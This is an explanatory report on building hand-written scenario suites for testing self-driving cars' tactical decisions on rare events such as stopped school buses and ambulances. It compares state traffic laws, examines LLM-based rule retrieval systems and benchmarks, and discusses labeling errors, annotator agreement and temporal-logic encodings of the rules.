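# Testing self-driving cars on hand-written scenarios of rare events: how the tests are built and what their scores show

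## Driving decisions, rare events and scenario suites

A scenario suite is a fixed set of traffic situations, each with a correct answer, that researchers use to test self-driving cars' decisions. For example, an item might describe a school bus that has stopped on the far side of the road, facing an approaching car, with its red lights flashing. The car could keep its speed, accelerate, or slow down and stop. If only paint separates the two directions of traffic, the car has to stop. If a median divides the road, the Massachusetts driver's manual allows the car to pass, so keeping its speed is a correct answer. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, included a divided-road item of this kind in the 30 scenarios they wrote at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

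Such a suite checks only whether a system chooses the right manoeuvre in situations that are rare in ordinary driving but covered by a rule. The bus scenario makes a good item because most licensed drivers have learned the rule at some point, and because one detail, the median, reverses the correct answer.

### What the tests are testing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within permitted conditions, with no human driver. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over. Level 4 removes this requirement, but the system drives only in restricted areas or conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes its system as Level 4.

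Those restrictions make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the developer permits the system to drive. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, sketches an ODD for an imaginary city robotaxi. The taxi drives on urban streets at up to 45 mph, in clear, calm and dry weather, by day or at dawn or dusk. Anyone who writes a suite has to keep the ODD in mind. A question about overtaking on black ice would not be a useful test of this taxi, because its only task on ice is to recognise that it has left its ODD and stop safely.

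A driverless car can also get remote assistance, which is information or advice from a human elsewhere who does not steer the car. This assistance can introduce an error, as it did in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on an undivided road and sent a remote agent a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus's extended stop arms.

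Thorn and colleagues divide the work of an automated driving system into sensing, perception, world modelling, and navigation and planning. In the school bus example, cameras, radar and laser scanners register a large object ahead. Perception software classifies it as a school bus and, if all goes well, detects the flashing lamps. The world model tracks the bus and the people near it and predicts where they will move next. Planning software then chooses to stop and sends the commands to the steering and brakes.

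The suites are presented as tests of one step, the choice of response. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of considerations in driving. Strategic considerations concern the whole trip, such as arriving on time. Tactical ones concern dealings with other road users, such as yielding or overtaking, and operational ones concern braking and steering from moment to moment. The bus question is tactical. Cai and colleagues designed their system only for tactical decisions, which they assume need an update about once a second, and they leave the car's path and wheel control to separate modules.

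There is a reasonable argument for testing a car's decision-making on its own. Thorn and colleagues set out principles for their own tests, including that testers should isolate variables and test at the lowest level of integration they can. If a whole car drives past a bus, an observer knows that something failed but not what. A written question removes this doubt because the writer supplies the facts, such as that a bus has stopped with its lights flashing. But for the same reason, it can't test whether the car would get those facts right. In Austin, the error that the NTSB describes was about just such a fact. Even a decision-maker with perfect knowledge of Texas law would have driven on if it had accepted the agent's answer.

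### Why rare events need their own tests

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed testing highly automated vehicles by deliberately varying the situations they face, because they considered proving safety by distance driven economically unacceptable. Recorded driving has a similar weakness because most of it is uneventful. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said that under 1% of the data from her company's fleet is useful, according to a February 2026 article in the trade publication Tech Brew. Cai and colleagues invented some of their scenarios because existing datasets generally do not cover a stopped school bus on a divided road or an ambulance coming up from behind.

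Average scores add to the problem because they can hide a car's repeated failure on a rare event. In the same article, Russell Ong, a product manager at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned to aim for something like 99.997% rather than 99.9%. Suppose that stopped school buses make up two in every 100,000 situations a car meets, and that the car breaks the law at every stopped bus but handles everything else correctly. It would score 99.998%, above the stricter target. A suite that scores school-bus scenarios separately would expose the failure, at least if it lies in the car's decision.

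The industry calls such situations "edge cases", a term people use in two ways. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, uses it for "the unknowns", odd things that nobody foresaw. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. A school bus hardly qualifies in this sense, since buses are fairly common and the rule is public. This report uses the term more broadly, for any situation that is rare in ordinary driving and calls for a special rule or unusual behaviour. The difference matters because hand-written suites can contain only situations that somebody thought to write down. Olson doubts that collecting cases can ever be enough, because new ones keep appearing, and he hopes instead for systems that can reason about situations they have not met. The suites are not evidence against his view and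 may even suit it, since a scenario that a system has never seen is one way to test whether it can reason from a rule.

### Three levels of description

"A car approaches a stopped school bus" describes one situation or infinitely many, depending on how much the writer leaves open. Menzel and colleagues introduced three levels of description to distinguish how much is left open. They illustrate the levels with a car following a truck round a bend, but the school bus example also works, using numbers from the track test that Thorn and colleagues drafted.

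A *functional* scenario describes a situation in words that experts can read and argue about. For example, a car on a straight, undivided, multi-lane road approaches a bus that has stopped in an opposing lane with its lights and stop signs activated.

A *logical* scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each one a range. The car travels at 40 to 105 km/h and the bus is stationary. Lanes are at least 3.6 metres wide and the wind blows at no more than 10 metres per second. The writer can also specify how often each value occurs in real traffic and how variables depend on each other. Similarly, Thorn and colleagues vary the minimum starting distance with the car's speed, from 30 metres for the slowest car to 105 metres for the fastest.

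A *concrete* scenario fixes every variable at one value, such as 40 km/h, 35 metres, lanes of 3.6 metres and no wind. A continuous range can produce any number of concrete scenarios. Thorn and colleagues chose six, combining three speeds with two directions of approach. The term "concrete" is itself ambiguous, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories.

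To become a test, a concrete scenario also needs criteria for passing and failing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows an international standard in defining a test case as the combination of the two. In the oncoming bus scenario, the car passes the test if it stops before its front bumper is level with the bus's.

The speed and distance set in a scenario determine how hard the car must brake, even when the description in words stays the same. A car moving at speed *v* that must stop within a distance *d* needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. If the car is already at full speed at the minimum distance, that comes to about 2 metres per second squared at 40 km/h, which is gentle braking, and about 4 at 105 km/h, which passengers will notice. These figures ignore the time the system takes to react.

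The items in a written suite stay at the functional level. They usually give no speed or distance, so "slow down" can be the right answer whether or not the car has room to do it. Menzel and colleagues held that only concrete scenarios convert directly into tests that a vehicle can run. A text item therefore tests whether the system can recall the rule and recognize that it applies, much like a learner driver's theory paper.

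A small wording error in a scenario can change which driving decision is correct. In the school-bus procedure of Thorn and colleagues, the list of road characteristics specifies a divided highway "or similar", but the description of the oncoming-bus test specifies an undivided one. To pass the test, the car must stop. Under the Massachusetts rule that Cai and colleagues used, whether the car has to stop depends on whether the highway is divided.

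### Language models and retrieval

A conventional planning program works on positions and speeds and cannot read text, so it cannot take a written theory test. The recent suites exist largely because a newer kind of system, the large language model, can. Such a program has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that also accepts images. On the road, it turns camera pictures into a description of the scene. For the hypothesised scenarios, which were written from a rule or from imagination, the researchers supplied the description themselves.

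Such a model's knowledge of traffic law is broad but unreliable on details. Rules differ between states and cities, and a model may output a rule that does not exist, an error known as hallucination. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program cuts the legal texts into passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program does the same with the description of the traffic scene, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the language model with the question. Cai and colleagues search twice, first for paragraphs and then for sentences within the best paragraphs, and keep the five closest sentences.

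The model then sorts the retrieved rules into binding and advisory and gives each candidate action two yes/no labels. The compliance label records whether the action obeys the binding rules, and the safety label records whether it also follows the advisory ones. The system selects actions labeled yes on both. To use the system in another state, its operators replace the documents without changing the model.

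This makes the system easier to inspect, since a reader can look up the sentence on which a decision rests. The decision can still be wrong, because the search can miss the relevant passage or the model can misapply a passage it was given. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes language models with retrieval as a promising route to lawful driving, but finds that connecting sensor data to reasoning in language still needs work. A plain-text suite uses no sensor data, so it does not test that connection.

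### Earlier lists of required behaviour

Lists of what a self-driving car must be able to do are older than the language models. In 2012 California passed a law requiring its Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for automated vehicles by January 2015. The department sought advice from PATH, a research partnership between the University of California, the state's transport department and others. *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California* (Nowakowski and Shladover, 2014) explains how the idea of a list arose. Regulators had no technical standards to cite, and developing proper performance tests would have taken far more effort than the deadline allowed. At most, they could name minimum behavioural competencies and verify that manufacturers had tested for them. The paper calls these competencies "necessary, but by no means sufficient".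 It adds that a safe vehicle must both drive competently in traffic and cope with internal faults, which are separate abilities.

PATH consulted widely on the rules as a whole, through a workshop with almost 200 participants, meetings with developers and a panel of industry experts. But the consultation covered everything from test drivers to vehicle registration, so it is weak evidence that anyone checked the list of manoeuvres for gaps. The list that PATH published in 2015, which Thorn and colleagues reprint, has 18 entries, including merging onto a freeway, navigating intersections and detecting work zones. School buses are missing. Emergency vehicles are included, but that entry covers only detecting them, while most entries about other road users use the words "detect and respond".

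Thorn and colleagues documented their method more fully. They collected 24 automated-driving products and concepts from press releases, popular media and technical literature, grouped them into seven types and studied three more closely: a traffic-jam pilot, a highway pilot and the city robotaxi. For each, they wrote down a plausible ODD, listed the objects and events the vehicle could meet there, and ranked these by a rough estimate of likelihood and severity. This produced a list of 19 detection and response behaviours, which this time covered school buses. Thorn and colleagues compared their list with one that Waymo had published in 2017, which also covered school buses.

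Thorn and colleagues included school buses because they considered what a car might meet on its roads. Crash statistics would not have led them to do so. The figures they used for ranking cover collisions between two light vehicles and sort them by how the vehicles were moving. A stopped vehicle ahead accounts for a fifth of the total, and school buses have no category. The whole framework relies on similar engineering judgement. The project included no testing, and several tolerances in the draft procedures are still written as "X".

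Industry later adopted the approach with similar reservations. AVSC (2021), a consortium of automated-vehicle developers, recommended assessing behavioural competencies as a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment.

An entry such as "detect and respond to school buses" doesn't specify the road, the side of the road or the response required, so nobody can mark an answer to it. To write more specific questions, Cai and colleagues started from the rules instead. They read through Boston's traffic regulations and the driving manual and hand-picked situations that they thought might trouble a human or automated driver.

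## Turning traffic codes and driver manuals into scenarios

Hand-picking scenarios leaves little record of the choices made. Cai and colleagues describe the search for their 30 scenarios in one sentence, so a reader cannot tell which rules they considered and dropped. Anyone who writes such a scenario still has to choose the documents, pick a rule, list its conditions and exceptions, invent a situation that triggers each one, and decide what to leave unsaid.

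### The documents and their legal force

In the United States, states write most traffic law, and cities add their own rules. For Boston, Cai and colleagues gathered five kinds of sources, which differ in how binding they are on drivers.

| Source | What the collection holds | Legal force | Example from the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| City rules | Boston's articles on one-way streets and on operating vehicles | Binding in Boston | No overtaking at an intersection |
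| State statute | Massachusetts General Laws, chapter 89, sections 1 to 12 | Binding across the state | Left turn on red allowed from one one-way street into another |
| Driver's manual | The chapters on rules of the road and special driving situations | Official summary of the law, mixed with advice | Oncoming cars may pass a school bus on a divided road |
| Court cases | Twelve Massachusetts rulings on traffic violations | Guide to how courts apply the statutes | Moving onto the shoulder without an emergency is a lane violation |
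| Driving norms | Ten American customs | None | Cars take turns where a lane ends |

The manual is the easiest of these to turn into scenarios because it is written in plain language and sorted by situation. But often only the verb shows whether a sentence states law or advice. A driver *must* stop for a school bus with flashing lights, and *should* proceed slowly afterwards and keep looking for children. If the language model in the UCLA system took the advice as law, it would mark pulling away quickly as illegal when it is only unwise.

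The norms have no legal force, and Cai and colleagues kept only those that a driver can follow without breaking a rule. This excludes some of the most common driving habits, such as keeping pace with traffic that is moving slightly over the speed limit.

A collection of traffic laws can miss a rule by leaving out the chapter that contains it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Chapter 89* is titled "Law of the Road", but the school-bus rule is in the next chapter, at *Mass. General Laws c.90 § 14*. The UCLA collection therefore had only the manual's paraphrase of this rule, and the school-bus item cites the manual. The paraphrase differs from the statute in ways that can change an answer.

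Traffic codes and driver manuals also change. The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles revised its manual in April 2026, according to the date in its Chinese edition, *驾驶员手册* (2026). Anyone who reuses a test suite from 2024 has to check its answers against the new text.

### The school-bus rule, condition by condition

The Massachusetts statute applies when a vehicle marked "SCHOOL BUS" has stopped to let pupils on or off and its red lamps are flashing. An approaching driver must stop before reaching the bus and wait until the lamps are off, unless a police officer directs traffic to move. A driver coming from the opposite direction on a divided highway need not stop.

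Leaving the officer aside, the duty to stop has a simple logical form:

stop = F and P and not (O and D)

Here F means that the lamps are flashing, P that pupils are getting on or off, O that the car is coming from the opposite direction, and D that the highway is divided. A writer can check that each condition makes a difference by changing one at a time, and five scenarios are enough:

1. The car comes up behind the bus on a divided highway, with the lamps flashing and pupils boarding. It must stop.
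2. The scene is the same, but the lamps are off. The rule does not apply.
3. The lamps are flashing, but the bus has broken down and no pupils are getting on or off. On the statute's wording, the rule does not apply.
4. The lamps are flashing and pupils are boarding, but the car faces the bus across the divider. It need not stop.
5. The car faces the bus in the same way, but nothing divides the road. It must stop.

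A single item from this list is weak evidence. For example, a car that ignored every school bus would still get the UCLA item on the divided road right, which matches scenario 4. Only a pair such as scenarios 4 and 5 can show that the divider affects the system's decision.

The Massachusetts texts differ on when the car may move off. Under the statute, it must wait until the warning signals are off. Under the driver's manual, in an edition from before the 2026 revision, it may go when the lights stop flashing *or* the stop sign folds back. The state transport department (MassDOT) requires both in *MA RMV Reminds Drivers of School Bus Safety Rules* (2026). If the stop sign folds back while the lights are still flashing, the car may go under the manual but not under the statute. If the lights go out first, the car may go under the statute, at least if "warning signals" means only the lights,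 but it must wait for the stop sign under MassDOT's rules.

They also differ on what divides a road. The statute doesn't define it, while the manual and the press release require a physical barrier. MassDOT's *700 CMR 9.00*, a regulation on driving on state highways, defines a divided highway as one with separated roadways for opposite directions, but that definition applies only within the regulation. A grass strip separates two roadways but is hardly a barrier, so a writer who puts one in a scenario has to record which text the answer is based on.

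The Texas rule is more exact. Under section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*, a highway has separate roadways only if they are divided by a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier, or a dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane does not count, as the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Drivers Urged to be Extra Cautious, Alert as New School Year Begins* also states. A car stopped for a school bus may move again once the bus starts moving, the bus driver signals the car on, or the bus's visual signal stops.

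California exempts far more drivers. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22454*, an oncoming car need not stop on a divided highway, or on any highway with at least two lanes in each direction, even if only paint separates them. According to the California Highway Patrol, a school may not place a bus stop on such a road if pupils would have to cross it, unless an officer or a signal controls the traffic. This restriction is the likely reason for the exemption.

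The table shows how the three rules apply to a road with two lanes in each direction, where a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing.

| Situation | Massachusetts | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car comes up behind the bus | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Car faces the bus across a painted line | Stop | Stop | Need not stop |
| Car faces the bus across a left-turn lane | Stop | Stop | Need not stop |
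| Car faces the bus across a grass strip | Unclear | Need not stop | Need not stop |
| Car faces the bus across a concrete barrier | Need not stop | Need not stop | Need not stop |
| Car waits behind the bus, and the bus driver waves it on | Wait | May go | Wait |
| Car waits behind the bus, which moves off with its lamps still flashing | Wait | May go | Wait |
| Car waits behind the bus, the lamps go off and the stop arm folds back | May go | May go | May go |

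One rule gives eight scenarios here, and the states agree on only three of them. More scenarios could cover the amber lamps that signal a bus is about to stop, since MassDOT asks drivers to slow down and prepare when they see them. Others could place the bus off the public highway, because California's rule covers private roadways and the Rhode Island DMV applies its rule in parking lots too. Rhode Island also counts grass as a divider, a case Massachusetts leaves open.

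A test item has to include every fact that changes the answer. Cai and colleagues' short label for their school-bus item includes the divided road but not which side of it the bus is on. A car behind the bus must stop even on a divided road, so the full description has to include the side. The writer can leave out facts that a reader will assume, such as the absence of a police officer.

An item's wording also affects its difficulty. A system that reads "a divided road" already has the legal category, while one that reads "a strip of grass two metres wide" has to work out the category, which is closer to the problem a car would face with its own camera images.

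### Yielding to an emergency vehicle

The rule for emergency vehicles is much shorter. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 7A* requires every driver to move immediately as far as possible toward the right-hand curb when a fire engine, police car or ambulance approaches on an emergency call, and to stand still until it has passed. Section 545.156 of the Texas code also requires the car to be clear of any intersection. Under the Texas rule, most emergency vehicles must use both a siren and lights, but a police car needs only one.

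**From behind.** This is the simplest case. The car must pull to the right and stop, and the Massachusetts manual expressly prohibits rolling along slowly instead.

Neither statute limits the duty to one direction of travel or makes an exception for divided roads, so the duty applies to an oncoming ambulance even across a divider. A scenario writer who applied the school-bus rule's divided-road exception here would therefore mark the wrong answer as correct.

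Read literally, the Massachusetts statute would require a car in an intersection to stop there when an ambulance approaches. The manual clarifies that the driver must go through the intersection first and then pull over, and the result is the same in Texas. In another version of the scenario, the ambulance is on the cross street and the car has a green light. The car must still yield, because the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 7B* allows an ambulance on an emergency run to cross against a red light after coming to a full stop.

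On a street lined with parked vehicles, a car can satisfy the words "as far as possible" by moving over as far as it can and stopping. The wording is less clear for a car at the head of a queue at a red light with an ambulance directly behind it, because neither section specifies whether the car may edge over the stop line to make way.

Section 7B also suggests a good scenario that combines two rules, because it requires emergency drivers to stop for a school bus like everyone else. In this scenario, an ambulance comes up behind a car that is already stopped behind a school bus. The car has to stay behind the bus and pull over for the ambulance, and the ambulance has to stop too. A system that knew only the emergency rule might drive the car past the bus to clear the way.

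A different rule applies when the ambulance is parked. In Texas, on a road with two or more lanes in the car's direction, the car must leave the lane nearest the ambulance or slow to at least 20 mph below the speed limit. Where the limit is under 25 mph, the car must slow to 5 mph. A scenario based on this rule has to include the speed limit, which the other emergency scenarios can omit.

The answer format of the UCLA suite does not suit any of these scenarios very well. Cai and colleagues allow only turns, lane changes and going forward at a constant, higher or lower speed. The options don't include pulling over and stopping, so in an item about an ambulance, slowing down or moving right has to count as correct instead.

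### From 30 scenarios to 120 per city

In 2026 Cai and colleagues published DriveReg, a larger set of 500 scenarios for Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. Of these, 140 are real scenes with camera images. The other 360 are written descriptions, 120 for each city, and follow a more systematic plan than the original 30. In each city, 100 "normal" scenarios cover every category of regulation and every section of the documents, with one or two straightforward rules each. The other 20 are "hard" scenarios, which involve rules specific to the region and conditions under which three or more rules apply, such as a school bus at an intersection where the traffic signals have failed.

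The Boston scenarios fall into these categories:

| Category | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Right-of-way rules | 20 |
| Intersections | 15 |
| Pedestrians | 15 |
| Special driving situations | 11 |
| Pavement markings | 10 |
| Service vehicles | 8 |
| Rules for passing | 8 |
| Traffic signs and signals | 8 |
| Roadway construction | 5 |
| Hard cases | 20 |

A writer who works through every section under this plan is less likely to skip a dull topic than one who picks scenarios by hand. But the plan also makes the suite follow the layout of the documents. Several category names, such as "Rules for Passing" and "Special Driving Situations", are headings in the Massachusetts manual. Right-of-way rules have four times as many scenarios as roadway construction, and the plan doesn't base this ratio on how often cars meet either situation or how much harm a mistake would do.

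Each rule also gets little coverage. Cai and colleagues count 562 rules in DriveReg, compared with 24 to 54 in three earlier rule-based datasets. Since most scenarios involve only one or two rules, the average rule can appear only once or twice in the whole set. That is enough to check whether a system can find and apply the rule in a typical case, but not to test the exceptions, because the school-bus rule alone filled eight rows above.

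Writers can't simply copy items between cities, either. A Boston item in which a car faces an oncoming school bus on an undivided four-lane road has the opposite answer in Los Angeles. The same turn can also be a different manoeuvre in another city. Cai and colleagues use a right turn on red to show their system adapting to local law, because Boston generally allows the turn and Singapore forbids it. But cars in Singapore drive on the left, so a right turn there crosses the oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in Boston.

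### Matching laws to scenarios automatically

Reading a code by hand is slow, and a reader can miss a provision in an unexpected chapter. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the link between laws and scenarios. They began with a taxonomy, a tree of 227 labels for features of a traffic scene, such as a T-intersection or a stop line. Its main branches are road, infrastructure, traffic management, environment, objects and digital information. They then split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation, and marked by hand which labels apply to each provision.

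The language model Qwen3-8B had to reproduce these marks. It answered about 70,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each provision and label, about whether the provision describes a scene with that feature. Without help, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it chose were correct. For example, it often labeled provisions about traffic lights "intersection" or "crosswalk" as well, even when they specified neither.

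To reduce these false matches, Jian and colleagues trained a "soft prompt" for each label, a short series of numbers that goes into the model along with the text and steers its answer. The model stays unchanged. It still found 95% of the correct labels, and the share of its choices that were correct rose to 76%. The F1 score, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.304 to 0.804. The best competing method, a form of retrieval, reached 0.513.

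Once provisions and scenes are labeled, the law for a scene can be found by comparing sets. If K is the set of labels on a provision and Q is the set of labels on the scene, the provision is selected when K ⊆ Q, meaning that the scene has every feature the provision requires. An extra label on a provision adds a false requirement, so the comparison can miss the provision in scenes where it applies. An exception such as "except on a divided highway" depends on the absence of a feature, and the comparison can handle it only if the taxonomy has a label for undivided roads.

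Jian and colleagues took their scenes from OnSite, a public set of 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios drawn from videos of high-risk driving and from roadside cameras. They cut these into 104,608 segments, starting a new one whenever a feature such as a road marking changed, and then merged all segments with the same labels, which left 896 combinations. A large set of scenarios can therefore contain far fewer situations that differ in law, at least as far as the taxonomy can distinguish them.

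The model then used the matching provisions to write what a car must and must not do in each of the 896 cases. Measured against answers the researchers had derived by hand, its F1 score was 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, each about twice the best competing result. The scores measure shared words, so a requirement can score high even if it lacks a necessary "not", and 0.733 does not mean that 73% of the duties were right.

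Jian and colleagues also built a monitor that detects violations as a car drives, and tried it on 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove through 15 scenarios on real roads with virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The designers deliberately chose situations in which human drivers often break the law, so these rates do not apply to ordinary driving. The results suggest that scenarios built around legal rules can expose faults in complete driving systems.

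Jian and colleagues work in the opposite direction from the UCLA method, starting with recorded scenes and looking for the law that applies. They therefore can't produce a school-bus scene that no camera recorded. But researchers could also use the same labels to find provisions that match no recording, which are the rules that most need hand-written scenarios.

### Situations without a rule

A suite built from legal texts favours situations that lawmakers foresaw, whether people or programs do the matching. One advantage is that somebody usually thought these situations common or dangerous enough to regulate. Another is that the legal provision gives the writer at least a starting point for the correct answer. The situations are also hard enough to be worth testing, as the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin showed.

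But lawmakers wrote these rules for the hazards of their own time. In Massachusetts, Chapter 89 still has a section on sleigh bells, and the section with the school-bus rule opens with the duty to stop for a frightened cow or horse. Neither chapter was written with driverless cars in mind. The Austin car went wrong after a remote agent gave it a false answer. A writer working only from rules for a driver behind the wheel would have little reason to invent that scenario.

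A driverless car cannot follow some of the official advice as written. For example, the Massachusetts manual suggests making eye contact with other drivers at a four-way stop to judge their intentions. A writer can easily turn the order of priority at the junction into a scenario, but there is no rule for what an empty car should do when the driver opposite tries to make eye contact.

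## Deciding which action counts as correct

Even where a rule exists, the test writer still has to use it to label each action the car could take. Cai and colleagues use a short list of candidate actions and give each one two yes/no labels. A system scores by matching these labels, so any mistake in them makes the score wrong too.

### Two labels and a formula

The actions are turning left, turning right, changing lane to either side, and going forward. Turning and going forward each come in three versions: at the current speed, speeding up and slowing down. The route planner supplies an intention (left, right or forward), and the system keeps only the actions that fit it. If the intention is left, the candidates are the three versions of the left turn.

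With 1 for yes and 0 for no, compliance means obeying the binding rules, and safety means obeying them and following any retrieved advice as well. The decision is the set of candidates that carry both labels:

A* = {a : compliant(a) = 1 and safe(a) = 1}

Suppose a car in Boston is driving straight towards a crosswalk with nobody on it. Cai and colleagues count accelerating as "compliant but not safe", because no law forbids it but drivers should approach even an empty crosswalk with caution. Slowing down satisfies both the law and the advice, so it belongs in A*. Keeping the same speed is harder to label, because "caution" may or may not mean braking. Whether it also belongs in A* depends on how the labeler reads that word. If a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk, accelerating becomes illegal as well as unsafe, so its compliance label also becomes 0.

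Under these definitions, every safe action is also compliant, because the safety label already requires obedience to the binding rules. The formula would therefore select the same actions if it left compliance out. The compliance label is still useful for diagnosis, since it separates illegal actions from unwise ones. "Safe" here means only that an action follows the rules and the advice, not that a crash is unlikely.

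A* can also be empty, and the formula has no fallback for that case.

### The missing stop

Cai and colleagues kept the list of actions short for simplicity and to focus on traffic rules, and their 2026 paper uses the same list. The list does not include "stop" or "pull over and stop".

When a car faces a stopped school bus on an undivided road, the Massachusetts statute requires it to come to a full stop before the bus, but the candidate actions are to go forward at the same speed, faster or slower. If these are read literally, all three take the car past the bus, so all three are illegal and A* is empty. To get an answer, the labeler has to read "slowing down" as "slowing to a stop". A system that meant to brake to walking pace and roll past the children would then get the same score as one that meant to stop and wait.

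The ambulance items have a similar problem, because the statute requires the driver to pull over to the right and stop. Changing lanes to the right achieves at most the first step, and only if the road has a lane to the right. Slowing down only begins the second step. Whichever action the labeler marks as correct would not satisfy the statute by itself.

In an odder item, Cai and colleagues mark a left turn on red between one-way streets as compliant and safe "at constant speed". American drivers must stop before turning on red, and a car starting from a stop can't make the turn at constant speed. The label makes sense only if "constant speed" is shorthand for making the turn in the ordinary way.

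In other items, too, the meaning of the action depends on the scenario's title. In an item about overtaking at an intersection, "go forward (accelerate)" means overtaking. In one about driving on the shoulder, "go forward (constant speed)" means staying on the shoulder. A language model can work this out from the context, but the instruction would be useless to the software that steers the car.

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions built from the traffic codes and driving manuals of five countries. Its list of actions is longer, with 23 types that include yielding, pulling over, temporary parking, and using the horn and the headlights (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*). The list has no entry for stopping in the lane behind a bus, but each question offers four written answers, and a written answer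 can describe such a stop.

Adding two actions to the UCLA suite, "stop and wait until the way is clear" and "pull over and stop", would fix most of these items. The item about the bus on an undivided road would then have exactly one correct action.

### Two labels that need a second look

One of the published items is titled "Pass stopped school bus at the divided road", and Cai and colleagues label going forward at constant speed as compliant and safe. The title omits which side of the divider the car is on. If the car is behind the bus, the statute forbids passing and both labels should be 0, so a labeler working from the title alone could mark an illegal action as correct.

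Even the oncoming car's safety label is debatable. If an empty crosswalk justifies caution, a careful labeler might also want that car to slow down beside a bus that is letting children off.

The other item concerns a car on the through road at a T-intersection without signs. Cai and colleagues label going forward at constant speed as neither compliant nor safe. They quote the driver's manual, which advises drivers who may have the legal right of way to "make sure that the other driver is yielding". This is advice to a driver the law already favors, and under the paper's own definitions, ignoring advice makes an action unsafe but still compliant. The labels should therefore be 1 for compliance and 0 for safety.

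The quoted sentence doesn't justify the published label, though some other binding rule, such as a general duty to drive with care, might. The action may also be consistent with the advice, since a driver can check the side road without changing speed, and if the road is empty there is nobody to yield. The action could be fully correct, merely unwise or, if a car has already pulled out, possibly illegal, depending on facts that the title leaves out.

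This label affected the comparison between systems. GPT-4o without the retrieved rules answered "compliant, not safe", as the definitions imply. The full system answered "not compliant, not safe", which was marked correct, since Cai and colleagues report that it matched the labels for all 76 scenario-action pairs. With the label corrected, the full system would score 75 of 76 (98.7%), and GPT-4o without the rules would have one more pair right.

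### Who labels, and what one error costs

The UCLA researchers chose the written scenarios themselves and labeled the camera scenes by hand. Neither the 2024 paper nor the main text of its successor reports how many people labeled each action or how often they agreed. This omission matters because two careful people could easily disagree about the T-intersection, or about keeping a constant speed towards an empty crosswalk.

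The usual check is to have two people label every action independently, then correct their agreement for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of labels on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each labeler marks half of the 76 actions safe and they agree on 68, then *p* is 0.89, *c* is 0.5, and kappa is 0.79, which most researchers would accept. The eight disputed actions are probably more useful than kappa, since they show which scenarios need another sentence of description.

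One wrong decision out of 30 scenarios changes the score by 3.3 points, and one wrong pair out of 76 changes the pair score by 1.3 points. The T-intersection error affects only the pair score, because the action is unsafe under either version and stays out of A*. An error in a safety label is more serious because it can change the decision.

Label errors also change what a perfect score means. If one of the 30 decisions in the answer key is wrong, a system has to make the same mistake to score 100%, and a system that is right every time scores 96.7%. A system could fairly easily match a wrong label here, because it reads the same documents as the labelers and may misread the same sentence.

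Ma and colleagues relied mostly on language models to check their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each question and its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude then each had to approve the result, and human experts checked a random 5% of the questions that passed. All three models were later tested on these questions. A misreading they shared would have had a good chance of staying in the test, since people checked so few of the questions.

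Ma and colleagues report that 30 human drivers answered 100 random questions from each difficulty level and got more than 98% right. This is the better evidence for their answer key, because people who hadn't written the answers evidently arrived at them too. It rules out many bizarre answers, but not answers based on a false belief about the law that most drivers hold.

### Writing the rule as a formula

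A researcher can write the rule in temporal logic and have a program check each drive against it, instead of labeling actions one by one. Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added words for time, such as "always" and "until". The school-bus rule suits it well because under *Mass. General Laws c.90 § 14* a driver who has stopped may not proceed "until the warning signals are deactivated".

A translation needs four statements that are true or false at every moment of a drive:

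- *duty*: the car is approaching a school bus that has stopped for pupils with its red lamps flashing, and the divided-highway exception does not apply
- *stopped*: the car is stationary
- *level*: the car has reached the bus
- *released*: the lamps are off, or an officer has waved the car on

The rule then becomes two conditions:

always (duty → (not level until (stopped or released)))

always ((duty and stopped) → (stopped until released))

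The arrow means "if, then". "X until Y" means X stays true up to the moment Y becomes true, or forever if Y never does. In words, the car must not reach the bus until the car has stopped or been released, and once it has stopped, it must stay put until it is released.

Each of the following drives begins with the same UCLA action, going forward while slowing down.

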